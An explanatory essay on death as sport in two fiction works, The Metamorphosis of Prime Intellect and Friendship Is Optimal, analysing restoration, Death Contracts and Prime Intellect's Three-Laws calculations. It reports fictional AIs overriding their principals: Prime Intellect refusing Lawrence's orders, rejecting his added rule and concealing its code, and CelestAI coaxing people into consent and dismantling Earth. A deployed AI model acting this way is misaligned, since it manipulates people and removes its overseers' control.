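# Death as sport in fiction where a wish-granting AI can undo it

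## What are these stories, and how can an AI undo a death?

In a small group of science fiction stories, an artificial intelligence gains the power to give people almost anything they ask for, and has a standing instruction to do so. This wish-granting AI also ends hunger and disease, and fully restores anyone who dies or is injured. It does this so reliably that hardly anyone has reason to fear a permanent death. Some characters then go looking for mortal danger, and a few do little else.

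Two works matter most here. They appeared about ten years apart, and both are free to read online. The AI in one is instructed to prevent harm and the AI in the other to satisfy people.

### The two main works

Roger Williams, a programmer in New Orleans, wrote the short novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994. He had sketched an outline in 1982 but put it aside because he had no ending. The book went unpublished until 2002, when it appeared on the discussion site Kuro5hin. A print-on-demand paperback followed, and Williams later took over hosting the online version, as he recounts on his personal site, localroger.

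In the novel, a computer scientist named Lawrence builds Prime Intellect, a machine whose chips exploit a fictional quantum effect. It learns to move and rebuild matter at will, then moves all of humanity into Cyberspace, a world it completely controls. The characters call this event the Change. Nearly six centuries later, some fourteen trillion people live in Cyberspace. Caroline Hubert, who was 106 and dying of cancer before the Change, is now 690 and has a young body. She holds the top rank among the death jockeys, who die for sport and compete for status. According to the jacket copy, she has anything she wants except the sense that her life has meaning. Williams warns readers about extreme sex and violence, and the novel does contain extreme sexual violence. Suicide is central to some related stories.

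*Friendship Is Optimal* is fan fiction about the cartoon *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. A writer called Iceman posted it on FIMFiction, a site for stories about the cartoon. According to TV Tropes, a fan-run wiki that catalogues plot devices, it dates from late 2012 and Iceman wrote it partly to draw attention to AI safety. In the story, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game, and Hanna, who runs the studio, builds an AI in the shape of the cartoon's Princess Celestia to manage the game. The AI, CelestAI, has only one drive, to satisfy human values through friendship and ponies.

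CelestAI works out how to upload human minds into the game. Uploading destroys the person's body, and they live on as a pony in a virtual country called Equestria. CelestAI may upload only people who consent, though it is very good at getting people to consent. Residents who die in Equestria feel some pain and go to the hospital, unless they have asked to die and convinced CelestAI that death would satisfy their values. Some residents value fighting, so CelestAI lets them fight. Outside the game, it takes apart the Earth, and later whole galaxies, to build more computers. According to *MLP*, an essay on the cartoon and its fans, readers split about evenly over whether this is a utopia or a horrifying dystopia.

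### The Three Laws of Robotics

Prime Intellect's instructions come from Isaac Asimov, whose robot stories run on three rules that he first set out together in "Runaround" (1942). In paraphrase:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, nor let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so would break either of the other two.

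In the novel, one of Lawrence's earlier machines recites nearly the same rules, though it dates them to the 1930s. The rules are ranked, so a human's order never outweighs the duty to keep humans from harm.

Williams's plot depends mostly on the clause against letting people come to harm through inaction. Under a rule that only prohibited injury, Prime Intellect could do nothing while people grew old. Once it has read a medical encyclopaedia and understood that Caroline is dying of age, as everyone else eventually will, doing nothing breaks the rule. In "Little Lost Robot", Asimov had already shown how awkward this clause could be. People in the story work near low doses of radiation, and their robots keep destroying themselves to rescue workers who are in no real danger. The designers build some robots without the clause, but this creates a worse problem, because such a robot could drop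 a weight over someone's head and then choose not to catch it.

CelestAI has no law against harm as such. It presumably keeps its ponies alive because a dead one has no values left to satisfy.

### Four kinds of protection

An AI that wants to keep someone alive can forbid the dangerous act, block the injury, repair the body, or restore the person from a stored copy. These methods differ in how late the AI steps in and in what the person remembers afterwards, which matters a good deal to anyone who seeks danger for the experience. Williams uses three of the methods in a single chapter, set when Prime Intellect is still finding out what it can do.

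In the earliest case, Prime Intellect forbids the risk. A man with a rifle opens fire in a television studio where Lawrence is appearing with the AI. Lawrence escapes unhurt and is willing to go back onstage. Prime Intellect refuses to appear with him if he does, even though he would be risking only his own life. When he says he will make it an order, it replies that it cannot obey. Lawrence remembers everything, since nothing has happened to him, but he never gets to go back onstage as he wanted. He later concludes that the military staged the shooting to test the First Law. If he is right, the gunman never meant to kill him, and Prime Intellect has behaved rather like Asimov's robots at the radiation site.

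An AI with more power can let people act and stop only the injury. A general named Mitchell points a revolver at Lawrence and pulls the trigger, and the gun vanishes from his hand. Mitchell's colleague Blake orders a nuclear strike on the square where they are all standing, but by then Prime Intellect has replaced every radioactive atom on the planet with a harmless one. The person is left unhurt but remembers the danger and any fear it caused. That fear would probably wear off after someone had seen a few guns disappear.

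Prime Intellect can undo a death by repairing the body after the injury. Caroline, still an old woman in a hospital bed, receives a drug overdose by mistake and her heart stops. Prime Intellect does not know how a human body works, so it scans one of the nurses for comparison. It squeezes Caroline's heart by direct force, feeds current into the nerves until the heart beats by itself, and then spends three minutes removing the drug from her body molecule by molecule. It then mends her damaged DNA and removes the tumours. Her brain stays in place throughout, so she remains continuous with the woman who had the overdose and remembers whatever she was awake for. Her pain also returns, because the drug had been suppressing it and Prime Intellect has not yet learned about that.

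The death sport depends on this kind of rescue. In the first chapter, a 22-year-old named Timothy challenges Caroline to a lethal obstacle course he designed, and she tells Prime Intellect beforehand not to intervene until she is about to die. She is aware of her own death as it happens. Then she is standing beside the course with her body restored and a trace of pain fading from the leg she broke on the way in. She remembers the course well enough to tell Timothy what is wrong with it. A jockey who forgot each match could hardly do that or improve much.

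According to the novel, Caroline does not die in that match. Williams writes that she is the only one of the trillions in Cyberspace who has ever been dead, but he is referring to an earlier episode in which she deliberately caught rabies. The disease damaged her nervous system beyond repair. Prime Intellect took fifty-six hours to realise this, and she did not exist during that time. It then had to "backtrack" and put her together again.

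The word suggests that Prime Intellect returned to an earlier record of Caroline, which would make this a case of restoration from a stored copy. A stored copy contains only what the person had lived through when the AI made it. Suppose an AI copies someone at breakfast and an accident kills her at noon. When the AI restores her, she remembers breakfast but has to learn about the accident from other people. If Prime Intellect did work from such a record, Caroline cannot remember the end of her most famous exploit. Prime Intellect allowed no more experiments of that sort afterwards.

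All of this requires the AI to treat a person as an arrangement that it can read and write. In *Technical Background*, his notes on the novel, Williams says he assumed the universe is a big computer because the story needed a world where Prime Intellect's feats were possible. Iceman uses uploading instead, so a pony in Equestria is data from the start. That makes it hard to say where repair stops and copying begins. TV Tropes only presumes that residents have some sort of backup. Memory is probably the better test. A pony who wakes in hospital, in pain and knowing why, has in effect been repaired, whatever method CelestAI used.

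### Difficulty, pain and permanent loss

Danger in ordinary life combines difficulty, pain and the risk of permanent loss, which people seldom need to tell apart. A climber on a hard route may fall, and the chance of falling is the difficulty of the climb. A fall will hurt, and she may permanently lose the use of a leg, or die. She cannot choose to face one of these without the others.

Elsewhere, difficulty, physical pain and permanent loss can occur separately. A game of chess against a much stronger player is very difficult, but the loser walks away unharmed. A dental patient may have a painful hour without attempting anything he could fail at. Someone who drops a wedding ring off a ferry loses it for good, without difficulty or physical pain.

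Restoration removes only the permanent loss. A climber whom an AI will restore is as likely to fall as before, and the fall hurts as much. Timothy has spent two years on his course and gone through it twenty-three times, and Caroline breaks her leg within moments of entering it. She does not complain that the pain is fake. Some of her objections are technical: he entered the course in a class that permits only deaths that could have happened before the Change, then filled it with science-fiction materials. But when he protests that it is just a game, she answers that this is the problem. She contrasts it with her own last years in a nursing home, where she lay in pain from cancer while a nurse stole her medication, and had no idea that anything would bring her back.

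An AI this powerful can also adjust the other two ingredients, though not through restoration. Pain is the simpler one. CelestAI keeps it fairly minor for everybody in Equestria, although residents can still suffer mentally. Prime Intellect leaves it at full strength for those who want it. Caroline's friend Fred has gone further and changed the rules inside his own house so that wounds heal only as fast as real ones would.

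Difficulty is a stranger case, because the granting of wishes threatens it. Caroline exercises to keep fit, though she could ask Prime Intellect for any body she liked. David, one of the main characters in *Friendship Is Optimal*, has to learn magic from scratch after his upload, even though CelestAI has already put the skill of moving a pony's body directly into his mind. Both can still fail at any given attempt in the ordinary way, but nobody in either story needs to attempt anything, because the AI could simply provide the result.

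In his notes, Williams attributes the trouble more to this missing need than to the missing danger. He argues that people are good at making things that wear out. A spear breaks, so its maker has to make another, and it is easy to see how the work leads to a full stomach. Modern technology aims instead at finished products, and he calls Prime Intellect the ultimate case, a crane that puts up every future building and never breaks down. He adds that he did not really agree with the novel's bleak view of people and technology when he wrote it, and that he has no answer to the question that ends the book. Death has a modest place in his picture of the older way of life, in which the spear-maker eventually dies and the children have to learn the skill again.

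## How does the death sport in The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect work?

Williams introduces the sport through an ordinary morning in Caroline's life. She wakes to a message that four people have challenged her and asks Prime Intellect for their records. One has died only three times and has no rating. Another, Timothy, has 116 recorded deaths, 103 of them in exhibitions, and a rating of 9. The other two have died fewer times than Timothy and are rated 6 and 7. Caroline is disappointed that none of the four is old enough to remember life before the Change. She picks Timothy because she thinks anyone rated 9 over that many exhibitions must have done something interesting, and she tells the others to come back when they have more experience.

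### Rules, classes and spectators

In a match of this kind, the challenger designs a death and the champion goes through it. The sport is closer to high diving than to boxing, because the champion is expected to die and is judged on how they do it. Partway through Timothy's course, Caroline wonders whether he is steering the hazards towards her or leaving them to chance, and decides that it hardly matters.

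The death jockeys constantly rate and rank themselves on inventiveness, daring and "many other factors", but Williams never explains who awards the scores or how high the scale goes. The designer's work evidently counts as well as the performer's daring, since Prime Intellect describes Timothy as very imaginative and artistic.

Exhibitions fall into classes. Caroline mentions Authentic, Pain, Adventure and Imagination, but explains only the rule for Authentic, which allows only what could really have happened before the Change. Thirty-seven of Timothy's exhibitions were in that class. At a party Caroline attends, when the sport is nearly six centuries old, the guests are debating whether to divide another class, Crime, into Victims and Executions.

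Before a match, the player makes a Death Contract, which orders Prime Intellect not to answer or help until the player is about to die or a set time has run out. Caroline asks for "standard Contract" and a number of hours, feels a buzz confirming that the AI has heard, and can then no longer contact it for help. Timothy could still stop the match, because it takes place in his world. Otherwise it ends when the hours are up or when she is close enough to death to trigger the First Law, and Prime Intellect restores her with her memory intact.

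Spectators watch all this, often with senses sharper than human ones. Several hundred people attend another of Caroline's exhibitions in the same chapter, and they keep her and its designer talking for more than an hour afterwards. The exhibitions can also help party hosts attract people. Everyone in Cyberspace has unlimited food and drink at home, so a host needs famous guests or something worth looking at, such as a good death.

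Soon after the Change, people treated dying as a parlour trick or a private ritual, and within months they were holding impromptu competitions for the most savage or original death. Caroline standardised the contract and helped organise the circuit, although she hates everything formal and social about Cyberspace. Her friend Fred, a murderer who was awaiting execution when the Change came, taught her to die with some imagination. He noticed the inconsistency but never mentioned it to her. Even he could see that she had a great deal of rage and needed an outlet for it.

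### The match with Timothy

Timothy grew up in an Earthlike world designed by orthodox Catholics. He signed for his independence at fourteen and has spent most of the eight years since as a death jockey. Prime Intellect suggests that he may lose interest once he has finished rebelling, and Caroline asks how a computer would know.

He meets Caroline in a meadow with a circle of admirers. He is handsome and well groomed, and everyone is wearing casual clothes typical of a Western city just before the Change. Caroline takes this as a sign that she is among amateurs. Anyone can take on any appearance by asking Prime Intellect, so experienced people are no longer impressed by looks, and the crowd at a death exhibition is usually much stranger than this one.

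Timothy formally challenges Caroline to accept "Authentic Death". He could make his own twenty-three trips through the course only because of restoration. In the ordinary world, nobody could test a lethal obstacle course on himself and then go back to adjust it. Caroline asks whether twelve hours will be enough for the contract, and he thinks it should be. Then she jumps into a hole in the ground.

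She uses very little of the twelve hours. The fall breaks her leg and leaves her in a tunnel that Timothy has made to look like a natural cave. As she goes through it, she finds fault with its design. It runs straight, whereas real caves twist because they follow the softer rock. The shaft she fell through should be a sinkhole with rubble at the bottom, but it is as regular as a lift shaft. Stalactites hang from the ceiling with no stalagmites beneath them, and one that falls turns out to be something like glass. In the next chamber she runs into an invisible cutting thread. It hurts her badly, but not enough to keep her from being bored, so she deliberately makes the trap fatal and Prime Intellect steps in.

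Timothy asks Caroline why she did that, and she tells him that a proper design would not have let her. He explains that the thread was diamond monofilament and that she was supposed to get past it, somewhat damaged, and carry on. When she objects to the material, he says that it is physically possible. Caroline considers that irrelevant. In her view, he is welcome to compete in Pain, Adventure or Imagination, but the thread is science fiction and does not belong in Authentic.

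Caroline is right about the rule as she states it. It requires only that somebody before the Change could have died by such a thread, whereas Timothy is asking whether physics allows one. But the rule is harder to satisfy than Caroline admits, because no death before the Change ended with the victim alive. Every exhibition in the Authentic class stops being authentic when Prime Intellect intervenes, however realistic the setting is.

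As the argument continues, Timothy tells Caroline that what counts is that she is pre-Change and the best. She answers that what counts to her is what she went through during her years in the nursing home, when "it was just the inky unknown and the pain." He protests that he was only trying for an artistic balance, and she replies that nobody has time to appreciate art in such a situation. "Why not?" he asks. "It's just a game." She says that this is exactly the problem, and leaves.

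Timothy means it as reassurance. If the whole thing is a game, she can enjoy the workmanship and forgive him the details. He is also factually correct, since every death he has seen was part of a game. He knows only from records and other people's memories what dying was like when the person did not know what came next. Even if he corrected the cave, he could not recreate that uncertainty, because any player who makes a contract knows roughly how the match will end.

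So her condemnation of his cave applies just as well to the circuit she helped organise and to her own place at the top of it. Timothy could fairly have asked why she keeps playing.

On a milder reading of her remark, she may be objecting only to Timothy's attitude, because he is playing at something that better designers take seriously. She does go on to two more contracts in the same chapter, and she praises a designer called Palmer, a Nazi and military history enthusiast. Palmer puts her into his scenario with no preparation. Although she speaks fluent German, he has altered the language so that she cannot understand what the people around her are planning. This clever change brings her a little closer to "the inky unknown" than Timothy did, but not very close, because she still knows that she will chat with Palmer afterwards, and she does. She eventually tells Prime Intellect that everyone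 in Cyberspace has been marking time since the Change, and she makes no exception for the good designers, which is hard to square with the milder reading.

### What the players compete for

Rank is the most obvious prize. Prime Intellect can give every person in Cyberspace a perfect body and a private planet, but it cannot put all of them in first place. Caroline is the best of the death jockeys, and an ever-growing crowd of contenders will overtake her if she stops working at it. She doesn't have to work to keep her two other distinctions. She is the thirty-seventh oldest person alive, which she regards as an accident, and she is the woman who caught rabies, a feat she can never repeat. She won't admit that she cares about being the best death jockey, though according to Williams that title is all she has.

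The players value invention partly because they run through familiar ways of dying so quickly. Caroline tried the ordinary ones early on, and a trap that might once have terrified her now seems dull. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, an essay on the novel, Williams describes a similar boredom that he saw among card counters in casinos. They had become so good at blackjack that they could hardly stay interested while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour, and the second million was tedious after the excitement of the first. He thinks that people enjoy a task because completing it changes them, and that a task they have mastered can no longer do this.

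The card counters were bored even though they played for real money, but Williams adds that their wins and losses were only short-term variations in a total that reliably grew. A bad night for a card counter was like a broken leg for Caroline, in that it hurt and then it was made good. Their boredom could have come from mastery or from knowing that every loss was temporary, so the example doesn't show that stakes, meaning what a person stands to lose or gain by an attempt, fail to cure boredom. The death jockeys have both problems.

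Some of the prestige goes to whatever is closest to life before the Change. The clearest case is the annual party given by a woman named Raven, who killed her own children and was under sentence of death when the Change came. She admits only people who killed someone before the Change, when a killing was permanent. About seven hundred thousand people qualify for a formal invitation. She turns away anyone who killed for a cause, in self-defence or as part of a normal duty. Caroline never killed anybody, but Raven makes an exception for her because of the rabies. The guest list is repellent, but it also bases status on permanent killing, which Prime Intellect has made impossible, so Timothy can't qualify however many exhibitions he designs.

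Caroline follows a version of this rule in her daily life by asking Prime Intellect for as little as she can. Her home is a white floor with gravity, and she types her instructions on a keyboard because typing is one of the useless skills she likes to collect. She lets her body age until she looks to be in her late thirties, then has it returned to about sixteen. Nobody asked her the first time, at the Change, and she repeats the process partly to remind herself of that. Each return also removes the tattoos that cover most of her skin. They are uniquely hers in a way that nothing from Prime Intellect would be. Fred does them by hand, and she rather enjoys getting new ones.

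Caroline is also defying the AI. Prime Intellect dislikes death jockeys, so far as a computer can dislike anything, and it gave up trying to reform her long ago. She insists on thinking of it as just a computer, because she believes that treating it as human is the first step towards forgetting how things used to be. Many others share her defiance. At Raven's party, more than four thousand killers toast Prime Intellect "for making the world safe from people like us" and then pour their drinks on the floor.

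The rebellion is limited, since Prime Intellect holds every jockey's contract, restores every jockey who competes, and presumably supplied the drinks. It also takes an unusual interest in Caroline. In a later chapter, Lawrence tells her that the AI treats her as a kind of bellwether, and that her drug overdose in the hospital first forced it to use its new powers on people. She is horrified to learn that she had a part in bringing about the world she hates.

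Paul Samael, who reviewed the novel, finds Caroline's wish for pain and death understandable given what she suffered before the Change, and also sees it as frustration with a meaningless existence. He calls her contrary, too, a person who most wants what she can't have. There is support for each of these readings, though years of agony in a nursing home would give most people a strong wish never to hurt again. Perhaps it matters that she now decides when the pain begins and roughly when it will stop. Williams offers a simpler explanation, which is that she discovered after the Change that pleasure and pain were still real, and that pain was more dependable.

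In his essay, Williams writes that Caroline and the other unhappy characters have each reached a point where they can no longer grow in a direction that interests them. Fred cannot kill anyone, Caroline's life has taken a direction she never wanted, and Lawrence cannot repair the machine he built. On this account, the sport is a substitute that Caroline can get better at when the thing she would have chosen is no longer available. Lawrence has also made a substitute of his own, which turns out to be much harder than anything the jockeys build.

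### Lawrence's Task

Lawrence has spent the centuries since the Change watching Prime Intellect for signs of trouble, using controls he can read but not alter. He doesn't want company. For nearly two hundred years, anyone who wants to see him has had to complete what he calls the Task, which is to cross a small planet of his own design on foot and by whatever other means they can find.

Both the Task and Timothy's course are crafted challenges, difficulties that someone designs for a person who doesn't need to face them. Timothy's course offered nothing beyond finishing it, but the Task leads to Lawrence. Prime Intellect grants almost any wish that doesn't affect someone else, so it won't take a person to Lawrence if he doesn't want visitors.

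Caroline intends to hold Lawrence responsible for what Prime Intellect did at the Change. She has discovered that it shut down every other living world in the universe and kept only static copies. By its own count, 429 of those worlds had life complex enough that it might have learned to use technology.

The Task begins at one pole, where Caroline arrives naked inside a column of blinding light. Lawrence has put up stone tablets on which he tells visitors that he is at the other pole and sincerely hopes they will fail. She is on a high mesa of bare rock, on an island about four kilometres across. After some hours a sun rises that is ten or twenty times as large as the Earth's and hot enough to kill anyone in the open. Caroline survives the first short day by running from one boulder to a better one, but she is burned. Then she notices that she is hungry, a sensation she and most other people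 have stopped expecting because Prime Intellect normally powers their bodies directly.

There is nothing to eat on the island, so she swims to a wrecked spaceship about a kilometre offshore. When sunlight reaches her halfway there, she dives repeatedly to stay out of it. The inside of the ship is completely dark. She feels her way along the walls, judges the height of a shaft from the echo of a handclap, and jumps a gap in the floor to reach a faintly lit sign. A handle behind the sign turns on the lights. After that she has food, tools and working doors.

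Few visitors get this far. Williams writes that four or five people a day accepted the Task and gives the number who passed each of the later stages. The total and proportions below are calculated from these figures, assuming two full centuries.

| Stage | People | Proportion of all who tried |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the Task | about 290,000 to 365,000 | |
| Restored the ship's power | a couple of hundred | roughly one in 1,500 to 1,800 |
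| Repaired its computer | fewer than 40 | fewer than one in 7,000 |
| Flew it to Lawrence | 8 | roughly one in 36,000 to 46,000 |

Most people who fail do so within hours, because of the sun. Very few people in Cyberspace are fit enough to swim to the ship, and most don't try until it is too late. Caroline's exercise and her collection of apparently useless skills, which had seemed like little more than stubbornness, are now valuable. Nobody who fails is gone for good, but the swim is just as long and the computer just as hard to repair as if death were permanent.

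Of the eight people who succeeded, five were death jockeys and three were fans who wanted to meet Lawrence. This doesn't prove that jockeys are better at the Task than other people, because we can't know how many of those who failed were also jockeys. The five jockeys had no business with Lawrence and took on the Task just to see whether they could do it. When they arrived, they congratulated him on an excellent puzzle and left. So some people who died as a hobby also enjoyed a long technical problem in which dying was only a way to lose.

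Caroline is not one of the eight, because she does not fly. She looks into the ship's core and finds rows of circuit boards, many shaken loose, and eventually recognises the design as the original Prime Intellect's. The obvious solution is to put the boards back and let the computer move the ship, but waking even a copy of that machine would feel like approving of it, so she refuses and decides to build a boat.

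No one has tried this before. She welds empty metal cylinders into an outrigger canoe nearly twenty metres long, fits it with a mast and oars, and bolts in the captain's chair as a seat. She loads enough food for two years. She sets out eighty-six days after entering the ship, and calculates from the way the island sinks below the horizon that she has about six thousand kilometres to go. She rows five thousand strokes, climbs from one end of the boat to the other to stretch, and repeats this ten times before she lets herself sleep. Later she has wind for part of the way, and the voyage takes 186 days.

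Lawrence watches her the whole time, worried about what she might do when she arrives. He could have Prime Intellect sink her with a wave or make her vanish, but he can't bring himself to do it, because he offered the Task and cheating would be cowardly. He decides to hear her out if she gets there, and to make the planet bigger afterwards. The Task stays difficult only because he chooses not to interfere. Timothy was in much the same position, since he could have stopped his own match at any moment, though he had less reason to be tempted.

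Caroline is more relaxed about the Task than her argument with Timothy would suggest. She knows that the spaceship never crashed and that Lawrence put it there, along with batteries that still work. She reasons that a player should look at a game from both outside and inside. From outside, the ship is a private symbol or a joke of Lawrence's. From inside, her burns are real and the ship may have food in it, so she provisionally treats it as a ship. She could have treated Timothy's stalactites the same way, but he was offering her another death when she had already had many, and in the Task she wants to make progress.

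The voyage absorbs her in a way the match did not. When she occasionally starts to get bored, she memorises the pattern of lines in the sky. By the time she lands, she has nearly forgotten why she came, and she takes a moment to recognise her own name when Lawrence greets her with it. If Williams is right that people are content when they can see how their work leads to a full stomach, then the boat is the closest thing to a hunting spear that anyone makes in Cyberspace, because each day's rowing brings her visibly closer to a place she could not have reached by asking.

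Later, on the island, Caroline tells Prime Intellect that she has not considered herself human since the Change, because a human being needs "something to fight, to resist, to work for", and now everyone is given everything. Yet she had all of these things during the previous nine months or so of building and rowing. She could reply, correctly, that Lawrence had left the materials for her and that nobody in Cyberspace needed her to make the journey. But that would mean she misses being needed, or having no choice, and a harder planet would not give her either.

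## Why does an AI bound to prevent harm allow the sport?

The First Law forbids Prime Intellect to let a human being come to harm through inaction, yet the AI leaves a player with a broken leg at the bottom of Timothy's shaft. It allows the sport by a margin of about six per cent. Lawrence gives Caroline most of the explanation on his island, where he can still read the numbers that govern such decisions.

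Part of the reason dates from the day Prime Intellect first learned to move matter. Lawrence saw roughly where this might lead and tried to add some rules while he still could. Causing a death directly was already the gravest violation of the First Law, at severity one. He made it a severity-two violation to alter a person in any way without permission, or to interpret someone's mind in order to understand or predict what they will do. He then tried to forbid the use of technology on a person's surroundings without permission. In Williams's account, Prime Intellect rejected that rule because it conflicted with what the AI was already doing under the First Law to save Caroline in the hospital.

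Lawrence doesn't mention these severity levels when he discusses the sport with her, but they fit it well. Healing a player who has asked to be left alone would count as harm, because it alters her without permission, but letting her die would count as worse. An AI with those priorities would have a reason to hold back while she is only hurt and a stronger reason to step in when she is about to die, which is the arrangement a Death Contract sets out.

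### Two orders from one person

Suppose Caroline makes a twelve-hour contract and wants to stop after three. She has now given Prime Intellect two conflicting orders, one to leave her alone and one to stop. The Second Law requires the AI to obey human beings, so both orders have a claim. If it always followed the latest order, no contract would last past the first serious pain, but if it always followed the earliest, nobody could ever change her mind. Caroline had to negotiate the terms with Prime Intellect, and Lawrence lost sleep over the contract's first use because he had never tested how his machine would handle this kind of paradox.

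People bind their later selves in ordinary life too. The standard example is Odysseus, who wants to hear the Sirens and survive. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he asks for release. Some psychiatric patients make a similar arrangement, often called a Ulysses contract, asking their doctors to treat them during a future episode of illness even if they refuse at the time. People usually defend these arrangements by saying that the earlier self has better judgement, since the song influences Odysseus on the mast and the patient expects illness to distort what she says.

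That defence suits the Death Contract less well. A player who begs to stop may be in a poor state to make decisions, but she also knows what this particular death feels like, which she could only guess at when she made the contract. She also gives up her safety to have an experience, whereas Odysseus gives up his freedom to be safe. In medical research, by contrast, volunteers who take risks may withdraw at any time, whatever they have signed.

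Caroline has died so often that her earlier self knows nearly as much as her later self, which gives her a decent answer that a beginner would not have.

Prime Intellect also has unusual difficulty telling which order to believe, because players perform for an audience and a cry for help may be part of the performance. Lawrence has made it a violation to look into the player's mind, so the AI can judge only by what she said before and what she is saying now.

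### The action potential

Prime Intellect settles such conflicts with a fraction called the action potential. There is one for each of the three laws. In Williams's definition, it is the impact under the law of taking some action, divided by the impact of not taking it:

action potential = impact of acting ÷ impact of not acting

"Impact" here means something like damage to what the law protects. If the fraction is above one, acting would do more damage than holding back, so the AI can leave things as they are. If it is below one, the AI must act.

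Most cases are far from the threshold. When a player is about to die, the First Law figure drops to zero while Prime Intellect restores her, since saving her does no damage and failing to save her would mean a death. The Second Law figure for a Death Contract comes much closer, falling to about 1.06 when the player changes her mind. Prime Intellect therefore judges breaking the contract to be only about six per cent worse than ignoring her plea. Lawrence tells Caroline that the sport might not exist if Prime Intellect had a slightly different opinion of it.

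A ratio doesn't show how much is at stake on either side, because 1.06 can come from two trivial considerations or two enormous ones. Lawrence once tricked Prime Intellect into displaying its ratio for showing him the code it has run on since the Change. The ratio was 1.065, and both the numerator and the denominator were very high, so the AI was badly afraid of showing him and very slightly less afraid of refusing.

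The margin for the contract was wider, at 1.12, until the case of AnneMarie Davis, the nurse who had earlier stolen Caroline's pain medication. After the Change, Caroline drove her insane under a Death Contract with no time limit. AnneMarie ended up permanently withdrawn, with Prime Intellect stimulating the pleasure centres of her brain and nothing else reaching her.

The rule against mind-reading does not stop people from having their brains stimulated for pleasure. Prime Intellect is not allowed to work out which neurons do what. But anyone can order it to stimulate a particular neuron, since that is a physical act that can be described without knowing what the neuron does, and then report whether the result was pleasant. Some people find the right neurons by trial and error, have the stimulation turned up as far as it will go, and never do anything else.

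After what happened to AnneMarie, the figure for the contract fell to 0.99. Prime Intellect would now have had to intervene if a player had second thoughts, and the sport could hardly have survived that. Caroline and the other jockeys began to specify a number of hours, which satisfied the AI that nobody else would end up like AnneMarie, or at least not as quickly and directly. The figure rose again, but only to 1.06.

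Some invented numbers show how a time limit could do this. Suppose that breaking the contract always does 112 units of damage and that the AI originally estimated the damage from ignoring a plea at 100, a ratio of 1.12. AnneMarie's case taught Prime Intellect that ignoring a plea was more dangerous than it had thought. If it raised the 100 to 113, the ratio fell to 0.99. A time limit makes the worst outcome less likely but still possible, and a revised estimate of about 106 gives the present figure. On this reading, the AI changed only its estimate of how badly a contract could end, not how much it liked or disliked contracts.

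The exception is Lawrence, whose contract has no time limit. Prime Intellect puts him in a separate category and lets him do things it allows nobody else to do.

### Fifty-six hours

Caroline's experiment with rabies showed how badly things could go wrong even when nobody was driven mad. She chose the disease in a medical library, declared an exhibition, and arranged with Prime Intellect that she would catch it and be confined while it ran its course. She mostly waited for ten days. On the eleventh, the disease began to affect her nervous system, and she felt real fear for the first time in years, as she had hoped.

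Then she was standing over her own dead body. She assumed that Prime Intellect had taken her out early, but it told her that it hadn't. The disease had destroyed nerve cells and reached the structures that made her conscious and able to remember, so the AI could not build a coherent memory of the last part to put into a healthy brain. It offered her a detailed recording of the missing fifty-six hours instead, which she accepted with very little gratitude.

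The explanation also clarifies how the AI had to "backtrack" to restore Caroline. Prime Intellect does not keep a stored copy of each person, because its rules forbid holding more than one copy of anybody. As it works, it makes temporary, partial records, which it overwrites when it needs the space. When it realised that it could not repair Caroline's main record, it pieced her together from these partial records, some of which it had already marked for erasure. Everything it needed happened to be there. When she asked what would have happened otherwise, it admitted that there was a small possibility of not bringing her back.

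A simple backup would have removed the danger, but the rule against duplicates prevented it. The rule is presumably meant to protect people from an AI that might misuse spare copies of them. It also left a small chance of permanent death in a world that was supposed to have none.

Prime Intellect nearly failed to undo a case of rabies. It called its own conduct negligent and said it would allow no repeat because of the small chance of failure. Rabies was no crueller than much of what the death jockeys do every week. Prime Intellect had already tolerated hangings, shootings and drownings, and it continued to tolerate worse.

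The AI applies the same principle to murderers. Just after the Change, many people wanted it to punish or eliminate the killers who were still alive. Prime Intellect refused, on the ground that punishment was pointless when they could no longer hurt anyone. It considered only what the killers could still do, and nothing they could do would last. Some people saw the refusal as a sign of moral greatness, while Caroline thought Lawrence had made a programming mistake.

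Prime Intellect is far more cautious about the alien worlds it shut down. Lawrence has repeatedly tried to persuade it to restart them, but it refuses because one of them might learn to do to humanity what Prime Intellect has done to them. Lawrence describes this as a very small risk of a very great harm. Prime Intellect lets Caroline die in agony as often as she likes but won't allow even a fish to live on a distant planet, because it decides each case by whether it could undo the harm afterwards.

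The principle has one large exception, the direct stimulation of pleasure. Nobody comes back from it, yet Prime Intellect still helps people do it. It restricted the contract that had led AnneMarie into that state, but everyone else can still choose it. This is probably because Prime Intellect doesn't regard those people as lost. They are alive, free of pain and getting what they asked for. Lawrence says that it counts them as human but has doubts, and Caroline then presses it on those doubts.

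### How Caroline argues Prime Intellect to a standstill

As Lawrence explains all this, Caroline notices that Prime Intellect has no settled definition of a human being. It used to identify humans by their bodies, but then people turned themselves into animals or gave up bodies altogether. It now counts something as human if it began in a human body and still asks Prime Intellect to satisfy its desires. Caroline points out that this is circular, since the laws tell the AI to serve human beings and it recognises human beings by the fact that it serves them. Lawrence agrees that this is the problem.

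Lawrence then shows Caroline, on his television, the action potential for reversing the Change, which is now 4.6. It had once stood at 37, which left the AI in no doubt that the Change should stay. When Caroline drove AnneMarie insane, it suddenly fell to about 12. Harm to one woman among trillions could hardly explain so large a drop, so the AI presumably took her as evidence of what might happen to others. The figure then drifted down over the centuries as human beings became stranger. Their strangeness counts against the Change whether or not disembodied minds are human. If they are, the suspended aliens look more human too, and keeping them suspended becomes harder to justify. If they aren't, Prime Intellect has let a great many people stop being human, which is uncomfortably like letting them die.

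Caroline is still under a Death Contract from the start of the Task, so Prime Intellect can hear her but is not allowed to answer. She speaks to it and watches the screen.

| What Prime Intellect hears | Figure for reversing the Change |
|---|---|
| Before she begins | 4.6 |
| Caroline has not been human since the Change, because she has nothing to struggle for | 3.8 |
| Reversal might make some people human again, but it is too late for those like AnneMarie | 3.2 |
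| Direct stimulation is a black hole: those who fall in are dead to the world, more will follow, and the AI will have to help them | 2.8 |
| Given unlimited time, everybody will fall in | 1.4 |
| The Change will therefore cause far more death than it prevented | 1.12, after wavering between 1.1 and 1.3 |
| Lawrence says that he agrees | 1.002 |
| Lawrence orders it to begin stimulating his own pleasure centres | 1.000, then 0.999 |

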